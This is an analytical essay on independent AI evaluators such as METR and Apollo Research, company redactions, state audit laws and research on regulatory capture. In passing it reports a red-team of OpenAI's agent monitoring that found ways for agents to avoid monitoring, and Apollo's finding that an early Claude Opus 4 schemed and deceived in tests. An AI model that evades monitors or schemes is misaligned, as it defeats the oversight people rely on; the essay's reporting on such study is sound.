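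METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. After helping to originate scaling policies, it gained unusual access to the companies that adopted them. For a study published in May 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It also gives the European AI Office technical assistance under contract and belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. Its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about incidents with AI agents to the US Senate in September 2026.

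All of this work is advisory, but it can change what a company does. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Their report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), describes several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which it trains models by rewarding them for good results. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every such run for its most capable models. OpenAI may already have planned the change, but METR had at least found the gap and could tell the public about it.

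Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, tests whether AI models deceive people or pursue hidden aims. In 2025 it advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic published this advice in its own report on the model. It then released a later version in which it believed the problem was largely fixed, but Anthropic alone decided whether that version was good enough.

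### What METR could see and publish at Anthropic

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, and its access and freedom to publish changed during these reviews. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, some of which appeared after the model's release. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

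In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Still, an evaluator that knows about a veto may soften a draft before the company sees it, and no outsider could detect this.

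That month Anthropic announced better terms, after Amodei had promised in September to let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) commits the company to giving a METR team access like an employee's and letting METR publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team would use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over findings, but it can still require METR to remove sensitive information in certain categories, and it decides what information belongs in them.

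On 5 November, METR published its most extensive investigation, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

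Readers could not see most of the reasons for this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers where it had relied on redacted evidence.

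METR's access did let it check what Anthropic had told the public. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. In August the company had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

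The public statement may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader told that a speed-up is "not yet" a factor of 2 could easily imagine 1.5. Only an outsider who had read both versions could point this out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

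Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore reached the same conclusion as its critics, but for different reasons. The timing suggests that METR's work influenced the announcement, although a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose this kind of information.

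Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Pip White, who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. METR, a private non-profit, had therefore seen evidence about a possible danger to the public that a committee of elected legislators requested and was refused.

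If the hidden pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could intensify the race that Amodei says he wants to slow. This gives Anthropic a good reason to keep them from competitors, but a weaker one to keep them from a committee willing to read them in private. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Congress can at least try to compel disclosure, whereas METR has only the access it has negotiated. Until somebody compels disclosure, everyone else must judge the estimate mainly by METR's reputation.

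### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No". The essay appeared in September, after Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges points out that a bank supervisor works for the government and has legal authority, while METR's staff would be guests whom Anthropic could ask to leave.

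Gyges also thinks METR is too close to the AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers sell access to their models. Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are a kind of payment.

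The essay's argument about METR's donors is more speculative. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

METR has some good answers to doubts about its independence. It bars donations from employees of frontier AI companies and has many other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute. In August 2026 it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably survive losing any one donor. An evaluator that deferred to Anthropic is also unlikely to have told readers that the company's evidence was inadequate in May, or that it had understated its acceleration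 in November. But we don't know what an evaluator with no ties to the company would have written with the same access.

The objections about access and staffing are harder to answer. METR can replace a donor, but only Anthropic can let it see Anthropic's internal data. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees. If a team of six can cover one developer properly, covering five would take 30 people and leave about five for everything else, including research. Access also creates security problems. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds several companies' secrets will attract more attempts like this.

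Anthropic has other evaluators, including SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has far more staff than METR, but it formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers. If independence means having no commercial interest in the developer, Accenture seems a worse choice than METR.

### How laws create work for evaluators

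According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three state laws on frontier AI rely mostly on disclosure. Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit. Large developers will have to find someone willing to audit them, so auditors won't have to persuade them to allow an evaluation, as voluntary evaluators do.

Massachusetts may go further still. In July 2026, the state Senate voted for a measure that *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes as an attempt to set the country's strictest state AI safeguards. According to *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (CFi.CN, 2026), it would require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to have an independent organisation assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk every 120 days. The results would be public, and violations could bring fines of up to $3 million, but the state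 could not use the results to stop a company's work.

An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer follows its own safety rules, so a developer with lax rules could pass easily. A Massachusetts evaluator would have to judge whether the model itself could contribute to a disaster, such as one that killed or injured more than 50 people or caused over $1 billion in damage. This assessment is more useful to the public but much harder to make. It also gives the evaluator more influence, because the evaluator's judgement replaces the developer's standard.

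The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with other large technology firms over the measure. Anthropic argued that the industry should not grade its own safety. OpenAI said such frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could help people defend themselves, and it preferred annual audits like those in Illinois. Both companies lobbied the state's legislators.

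Anthropic's support fits its public case for outside checks but is hard to reconcile with its draft federal bill. The draft would have overridden state rules on evaluation, presumably including the Massachusetts measure Anthropic was backing in August, and it required about two assessments a year instead of three. The override looks like a good example of the broad language Amodei later regretted. Anthropic may also have been supporting a rule that would cost it less than its rivals, since it was already working with evaluators. But OpenAI also works with METR, so the advantage is probably small.

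At an Axios event in October, state senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the measure, said that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards. A photograph in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) shows Anthropic's logo behind him. A small evaluator would struggle to match this kind of contact with lawmakers, though it doesn't mean that Anthropic wrote his bill.

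The measure may well fail for unrelated reasons. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that it is part of a large economic development bill. The House passed a version with no rules for frontier AI by 148 votes to 2, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile the versions since 30 July. The bill dies if they don't finish by 5 January 2027.

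### Who certifies and pays the evaluators?

Compulsory audits make it important to decide who counts as an auditor. After Enron's collapse, Congress created a board in 2002 to register and inspect the accountants who audit public companies. AI evaluation has no equivalent, and its methods aren't settled yet. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, said evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. She added that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, because good software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

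Without a public standard, developers have started to write their own. Anthropic's October announcement lists the qualities an evaluator needs, including expertise and independence, and rules out evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic also set itself a target of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. The criteria seem sensible so far, but if a government adopted them, Anthropic would have helped decide who is fit to evaluate it.

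How evaluators are paid matters as much as certification. Suppose an evaluator charges a developer $2 million per assessment and carries out three a year, so the next two years of work are worth $12 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that work from 10% to 40%, it reduces the evaluator's expected revenue by 30% of $12 million, or $3.6 million, almost twice the fee for the report. Anthropic's June framework suggested assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund, and either would weaken the incentive to write a lenient report. If an agency chose the next evaluator at random, a harsh report would not affect who got the work.

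Organisations that campaign for audits might gain from them, so it is fair to ask whether they campaign for the public's sake or their own. METR would not earn fees from developers under its present rules, but an audit law could bring it better access, more donations and more influence. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in early 2026 to promote independent audits of frontier AI, and said it did not intend to carry them out itself. It therefore has no audit business to protect, but an audit law would make its expertise more valuable and might give it a role in setting standards.

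Anthropic's draft bill would have made outside assessments compulsory, so an organisation that only wanted more audits should have welcomed it. AVERI's Nat Purser instead objected that the bill's rules could not evolve. Her objection, which could be right whatever its motive, fits a sincere concern with quality. It also fits Abbott's theory of professions, in which experts want the law to recognise their own standards as well as to create work for them.

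### Ngo's argument about power

Richard Ngo raised a broader concern in 2024, when he worked at OpenAI. Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, makes three claims about people and organisations trying to reduce the risks of AI:

1. The AI safety community is *structurally power-seeking*, meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power.
2. The world has strong defences against attempts to gain power, whatever their motive.
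3. The possible results of seeking power will become more extreme, because control over AI will be worth more and more people will fight for it.

Ngo doesn't think the first claim means anyone is selfish, and he accepts that nobody can achieve much without gaining some power. His examples of gaining power include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. He thinks the community does more of this than most other advocacy groups for three reasons. Its members judge actions mainly by their consequences, and power helps bring about almost any outcome. They feel an urgent responsibility because they doubt others will act in time. They also come largely from elites with similar motives.

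According to the second claim, good intentions may not help, because outsiders can't easily tell a group that wants power to prevent a disaster from one that simply wants power. Both will offer good arguments, so outsiders look at who would end up with more power. Ngo lists several kinds of backlash that had already appeared, including criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism, and a movement for faster development and open-source AI.

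On the third claim, he expects that people who take AI seriously early can gain a great deal of power if it becomes as important as they think. But as others notice its importance, the struggle for power will attract people who are far better at winning it.

Ngo's first remedy is legitimacy, which he recommends building by informing the public and creating ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power. Outsiders are less likely to see such work as a bid for control. The second is competence. More decision-makers will worry about the dangers as they become more obvious, so the ability to respond sensibly in a crisis matters more than existing agreement with the community. Ngo later added a third remedy, which he thought might be the most important in practice. It addresses a cycle in which people who believe they must *ensure* a good outcome try to control anyone who might spoil their plan.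 The resistance this provokes makes them more worried, so they seek more control and provoke more resistance.

The definition covers almost any effective charity, since such charities raise money and seek influence. The first claim is therefore distinctive only if the AI safety community does this more than comparable groups. Ngo gives plausible reasons to expect that it does, but no measurements. Supporters can point to how quickly members of the community have moved into official positions. Paul Christiano, for example, founded the research centre from which METR emerged, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the American government's institute.

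### Replies to Ngo

Critics replied that the companies seek far more power than the people trying to restrain them, and that Ngo worked for one of those companies. Gyges describes Anthropic as a trillion-dollar business, and METR's $71 million would be less than 0.01% of that. Ngo had agreed that the companies were strongly power-seeking, but argued that the public already expected this of them. He seems right that a company's worse conduct doesn't protect a non-profit from suspicion. But the critics' point is the important one if the question is whose power threatens the public more.

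Other critics denied that the AI safety community is a single actor. Some of its organisations refuse to fund others, and its members disagree about basic strategy. Events in 2026 support these critics, since the campaign group Encode attacked Anthropic's draft bill while METR was criticising the company's risk reports. Ngo answered that such differences look much larger from inside, just as two Protestant churches may seem nearly identical to someone of another faith. Outsiders who see a single movement will react to it as one, so Ngo's view may be more useful for predicting backlash. But real disagreements still make it harder for any one person or organisation to control the rest.

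Advocating for laws is also an ordinary part of politics. Trade unions, churches and environmental groups all do it, and a campaigner who persuades Congress to require licenses for AI models does not gain the power to grant them.

Ngo responded that most proposals for AI safety regulation would have people from the community judge which models are allowed. Whether this is true depends on the law. If a developer can satisfy the Massachusetts measure by hiring Accenture, for example, the community gains little control. A law that required evaluators to use one organisation's methods would be closer to what he fears.

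### The 2025 follow-up and the political attacks

Ngo's talk *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025) divides the history of AI safety and *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the main ideas. In the second, they founded organisations and raised money. In the third, which he thought had begun, they were influencing national governments and the world economy.

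He argued that this requires different habits. A funder can back many risky start-ups and live off a few successes, because a failed start-up loses only what was put into it. A bad law can do great harm, so someone shaping regulation has to make sure the effect is positive as well as large. As a warning, he cited the environmental movement, which he blamed for worsening climate change by blocking nuclear power. He thought people working on AI safety could make similar mistakes, such as concentrating control over AI in a way that makes a takeover easier, or regulating companies so clumsily that they can't adopt good safety techniques. He also didn't want people driven by guilt and a sense of heroic duty in charge of sensitive decisions.

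Ngo told his audience to discount his claims by about a fifth. The environmental example probably needs a larger discount, because cost and accidents also held back nuclear power, and he mentioned only briefly that environmentalists had helped fund solar energy. But his basic point doesn't depend on the example. A safety body with more influence can do more damage when it is wrong, even if its motives are good.

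The attacks he had predicted became more prominent. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, portrayed AI safety groups as a network funded by effective altruist billionaires, and accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of using the language of effective altruism as cover for trying to force its terms on the military. The company had refused to drop limits on how the armed forces could use its models.

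These attacks fit Ngo's second claim, but both men had other reasons to object. Sacks opposed strict AI regulation, and Hegseth was in a contract dispute. They might have attacked any organisation that stood in their way, however little power it sought. Ngo's explanation would have more support if a group with few connections campaigned for equally costly rules and met less hostility.

In a later review posted beneath Ngo's 2024 essay, a reader argues that Ngo underestimated how hard the hostility would be to avoid. The reader's view is that American politics polarises almost any subject that becomes important enough. Campaigners need public attention to get laws passed, but that attention turns the subject into a party dispute, and more cooperative behaviour would do little to change this. The reader may be too pessimistic about AI, since officials of both parties opposed a federal ban on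 state AI laws.

The evaluators have gained access despite the hostility. Between the first of these attacks and the end of 2026, METR raised its $71 million, testified to the Senate and moved a team into Anthropic's offices.

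## How good is the evidence that AI companies bend the rules their way?

Anthropic's draft bill became public only because Politico obtained a copy, and most contact between companies and lawmakers stays private. One leaked draft can't show what companies usually do. Researchers have looked for broader evidence by interviewing people who work on AI policy, classifying news articles, and counting companies' submissions to federal agencies. They have mostly found evidence about whether companies try to influence rules, and much less about whether the rules changed as a result or the public was worse off.

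### Which channels do companies use?

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for their paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer, several academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI.

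| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from deference to technical experts and admired executives | 7 |
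| Media capture | Shaping coverage, for example through sponsored content | 7 |

Interviewees said companies influenced the agenda by warning that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or by steering discussions towards technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A think-tank executive thought that Anthropic's scaling policy and the voluntary commitments of 2023 were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. California later required policies of that kind, which supports the executive's view, although its lawmakers may have taken the idea from researchers.

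On academic capture, one interviewee recalled an AI ethics conference where they asked a small group of strong critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had. The story suggests that ties to industry are common, but also that they don't stop people from criticising it.

The counts are only a rough guide. The researchers found their interviewees through lists of experts, searches and referrals. Information management and status differ by just two interviews. People at think tanks and universities see companies' panels and papers more often than their private meetings. Above all, the interviewees judged which channels were important, and nobody checked whether a channel had changed a particular rule.

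*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "mechanisms" of corporate capture, including lobbying, hiring former officials, breaking existing laws, and exaggerating what AI can do. The list draws on earlier research and on the discussions of seven experts, who met weekly for over ten months to go through reports about AI regulation. The team then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances.

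Twenty-five of the articles came from the experts' existing collection of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and moves between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. These figures depend more on who chose the articles than on how often companies lobby. Interviewees had singled out advocacy as important in 13 of the 17 interviews, and the Reuters figure for lobbying is most likely low because routine meetings with officials aren't news.

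Two people coded each article separately before comparing results. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for the remaining 35. Exact agreement is difficult with 27 options, but the lack of any overlap on more than a third of the articles suggests that the categories are hard to apply. For example, one coder treated a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government, and the other didn't. They settled such cases by discussion, dropping the label in this one, so the final count reflects one team's shared judgement.

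Coding news articles can show that a tactic exists and which arguments companies make in public. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15. But the method can't show whether an argument persuaded anyone, or whether it was wrong. A company that correctly pointed out a conflict between two laws could count as using the "inconsistent rules" narrative. Campaigners also hold private meetings and run publicity campaigns, but the coding doesn't count theirs, so we can't tell whether companies do more of this.

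The number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two around the first two summits to about three around the Paris summit in early 2025. Companies may have pushed harder, or Reuters may have changed its coverage. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure the extent of capture, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. That may be good advice, but supporting it would require evidence about laws and their effects.

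### Does status give companies influence?

Status is the channel in the table closest to standing. Wei and colleagues divide it into intellectual status, which comes from technical expertise, and social status. One interviewee said that executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as "old" and claimed that the "builders" of AI understood it too well to fear it. Another worried that companies could promote well-known figures who might not understand the technology, because people tend to equate expertise with a job in the industry. On social status, an interviewee at a European think tank thought that elected officials wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO" and so might echo his views.

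These remarks support the idea that success brings influence, but only the success that makes a chief executive famous, such as building something impressive or making a lot of money. No interviewee quoted on status described a lawmaker who trusted a company because it had been honest or careful, and the executives in these accounts used their status to argue against regulation. A reputation for safety may still help, but these interviews don't show it. We also can't tell from them whether the influence comes from an executive's fame or the company's size, since most famous AI executives run large companies.

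Some deference to status is sensible. The former staffer recalled a congressional hearing where former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave lawmakers real help mixed with points that suited their employer. Lawmakers who needed the witnesses' expertise were unlikely to know enough to separate the two.

### Do companies win by supplying more evidence?

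The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term *information capture* for cases where a company gains control over a decision by submitting more technical material than officials and rival groups can digest. Only one of the experts in the 2024 interviews mentioned it, although one might expect companies to use this tactic if they influence rules because they know more.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in public comments. When a US agency proposes a rule or asks for information, it opens a *docket* where anyone can submit written comments. The researchers took 40 dockets on AI from 10 federal agencies and removed very short comments and mass-campaign copies, leaving 2,664 comments. They used AI models to extract every source each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length. For a comment of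 typical length, their estimates imply roughly these numbers:

| Commenter | Sources cited |
|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 |
| Business | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 |
| Government body | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 |
| University | 9.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Extraction errors probably don't explain such gaps. The model found 81% to 90% of the citations that human readers had marked, depending on the kind of citation, and that difference is too small to explain a gap between four sources and nine.

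Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies rely on their own experience and leave the legal case to their associations. Anyone who studied only the companies' comments would therefore underestimate the evidence that the industry supplies.

The researchers also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis did so at least once, but just 38 of them made 55% of the self-citations. Only 10 of these 38 were businesses, while 13 were civil society organisations, 9 were universities and 6 were trade associations or coalitions. According to the paper's discussion section, businesses refer most often to their own research, but this contradicts the paper's own figures. Among research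 articles cited, 40% of the universities' citations were to their own work, against 16% of the businesses'. Businesses stood out because 64% of their citations to their own research were to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the view that comments alone are a means to information capture. This conclusion seems right but limited, because citations are a poor measure of how much an organisation knows. A developer can describe the results of its own safety tests without citing anything, and outsiders may be unable to check those results. Counting citations also doesn't show what a company has left out, and withholding information was a concern in nine of the 17 expert interviews.

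The low count might even be a sign of status. The researchers suggest that some commenters rely on assertion or their own authority, while others cite outside sources. A well-known developer may feel less need to prove its claims than a small charity does. Whether this works depends on whether officials accept unsupported claims more readily from some commenters than from others. The researchers couldn't test this because many of the dockets had not yet led to a regulation.

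### Can safety work be used to weaken regulation?

A company that tests its models carefully might use that work to argue that it doesn't need regulating. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) develops this idea from a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described how programmers wrote file-sharing software to get around copyright law. Wu distinguished avoiding an existing law from changing what the law will be, which companies mainly did by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that safety tests can also help companies change future law.

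They argue that a company first publishes a safety policy that ties its safeguards to test results. It presents the tests as rigorous, which makes its voluntary promise look sufficient. When a legislature proposes binding rules, the company replies that the science of testing is too young for detailed law and that government should help develop it. When Amodei wrote about SB 1047 in 2024, for example, he gave the "nascency" of this science as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In their account, research on testing then receives funding, the tests gain prestige, and the voluntary promise looks even better.

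Yew and Judge compare the arrangement to Wall Street's credit-rating agencies, and note that Britain's institute often keeps its test results private. This means a government body can reassure the public about models without showing the basis for that reassurance. Yew and Judge describe what safety work can do for a company but don't measure any effects, and they don't claim that the work is useless or that companies do it in bad faith.

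The two claims about testing are also compatible, because a test can be useful before experts agree on a national standard for it. Anthropic's later conduct only partly fits the theory, since the company went on to endorse SB 53 and ask for mandatory audits. A fairer way to check the theory would be to compare what a company says about the same evaluation when releasing a model and when talking to legislators. The charge has some force if the company relies on the result to release a model and tells legislators in the same month that such results are too unreliable to base regulation on.

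The paper's clearest link between a company's request and a law concerns open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. In 2021 Google asked the EU to make clear that the AI Act did not cover such software, arguing that it was critical to innovation. The final Act exempts AI systems released under open-source licences, except for high-risk and certain other uses. This matches Google's request, but open-source developers wanted an exemption too, so lawmakers might have written it without Google.

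### Is the danger weak rules or strict ones?

Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared that industry influence would produce weak AI regulation or none at all. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, duties that fall on the businesses using a model instead of on its developer, and an EU threshold set so high that it would cover few models. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, although public arguments about capture in AI often assume that large developers want strict rules to keep competitors out.

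Two of those three doubted that it was happening. One reasoned that developers had little to protect because they had not yet made AI a commercial success. This was fair in early 2024 but no longer holds. The other thought that regulatory barriers made no difference when training a single model could cost a billion dollars. That is plausible for the largest rivals, because a compliance bill of $20 million would add only 2% to such a cost. The same bill would be a much larger share of costs for a smaller firm that trains much cheaper models, if the law covers that firm. The former congressional staffer described a milder version of the same motive, in which a large company asks lawmakers to turn its existing practices into law. The company then has little to change, while its competitors must catch up.

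Other writers do worry about safety rules themselves. *Law Proofing the Future* lists three features that make AI prone to capture, drawn from the philosopher Thomas Metcalf's 2025 article *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*: the technology changes quickly, the companies know far more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who recognise how little they know then ask the companies they want to regulate for help. On this view, a frightened legislature that acts in haste may pass a law that suits the largest firms.

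These features are reasons to expect capture, but they aren't evidence that it has happened. We also can't predict from them which way the rules will bend, since a company could use its greater knowledge to get a law that burdens its rivals or to prevent a law altogether.

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh offer a broader theory in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?* (2025). They start from the political scientist John Kingdon's account of policy change, in which problems, proposals and political moods develop separately and a "policy entrepreneur" gets results by joining them when an opportunity arises. The launch of ChatGPT created such an opportunity. Khanal and colleagues argue that large technology companies can influence every part of this process because they also control the technology. This helps explain why a company with a proposal ready would do well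 after a crisis. But the argument rests on the companies' size and control of technology, so it gives no particular role to a good safety record.

Critics risk using "capture" to explain any law, since they can say that large companies wanted a strict one to crush small companies or a weak one to escape regulation. Carpenter and Moss guard against this by asking for an account of the public interest, but the interviewees could hardly agree on one. They gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, and although preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, they disagreed about most of the others. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, although many were uneasy about how much influence companies had.

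### Why agreement does not prove influence

Tran and colleagues report Carpenter's argument that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. Suppose a company backs ten clauses and lawmakers enact seven. If lawmakers would have enacted six of those seven anyway, the company made a difference to only one clause, even though 70% of the clauses it backed became law.

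Counting matches between companies' requests and the final rules can also miss influence. If a senator leaves audits out of a bill because she expects companies to attack them, the companies have affected the bill without asking for anything. The record would show no request, and the omission would look like her own choice. So a study that compares requests with results might overestimate or underestimate influence.

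How often an agency cites a company when explaining a rule is also a poor guide to the company's influence. Alexander Love (2026), cited by Tran and colleagues, analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a public comment, about two thirds of the time they made no accompanying change to the binding text. They often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, apparently to build a record that would hold up in court. Other research finds that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but recent computational studies of large numbers of comments find weak links at best between what commenters ask for and what they get.

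A convincing case would have to meet all of Carpenter and Moss's requirements. The removal of audits from SB 53 comes fairly close, because the record links the change to opponents' concerns. But nobody has measured what the audits would have achieved, so we can't say how much the public lost.

### How could a study separate success from size?

Even if the AI studies above showed that companies influence rules, they wouldn't show whether a good record helps them do so. Wei and colleagues asked about companies in general, Birhane and colleagues coded tactics, and Tran and colleagues compared types of organisation without rating their past work. Research outside AI comes a little closer. Cowgill and colleagues studied companies that grew by merging, which changes a firm's size without improving its record. Isolating the effect of success would require studying organisations whose record changed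 while their size stayed the same. Guo's study of court cases did follow changes in reputation, but it covered only two public agencies.

An experiment would give the clearest answer. Researchers could show legislators the same draft clause and randomly vary the description of its author. Some would read that a large company wrote it, and others that a small one did. Half of each group would also read that the company had a long record of accurate safety warnings, and the other half would read nothing about its record. Suppose the shares willing to use the clause were as follows.

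| | No record mentioned | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Small company | 30% | 40% |
| Large company | 45% | 55% |

In this invented result, a good record adds 10 percentage points and large size adds 15, and neither effect depends on the other. The researchers could also ask how closely participants wanted to check the clause, which would test Aghion and Tirole's prediction that a trusted adviser faces less scrutiny. With about 770 participants, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the usual level of statistical significance. Congress has too few members for this, but the American states have more than 7,000 legislators. The main weakness is that survey participants don't have to defend their answers, whereas a legislator who copies a company's clause into a real bill may have to defend it.

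Researchers could also wait for an event that suddenly damages one company's reputation without changing its size, such as an outside evaluator catching it in a false statement. They would list the requests that this company and a similar, unaffected one made to lawmakers before and after the event, leaving out any that an earlier draft already contained. Suppose lawmakers had adopted 30% of each company's requests before the event, and afterwards adopted 15% of the first company's and 28% of the other's. The first company's rate fell by 13 points more than the other's, so the damage to its reputation would account for about that much of its drop.

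This method uses real decisions, but it has its own problems. A company in trouble may change what it asks for, and a scandal at one developer can make lawmakers suspicious of all of them, which would hide part of the effect. With only about five leading American developers and a handful of frontier AI laws, a single unusual bill could also determine the result.

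## What stops or reverses this influence?

An organisation can lose influence over rules when a powerful customer refuses its terms, when a failure damages its reputation, or when a court or regulator intervenes. AI companies faced all of these in 2026. Some checks reduce undue influence, meaning influence that makes rules worse for the public, while others only pass the influence to a rival or to the government. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the check would also have stopped a competitor that wanted the same thing.

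### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, or even see how the military used the model, so the limits were only contractual. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had not treated them as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

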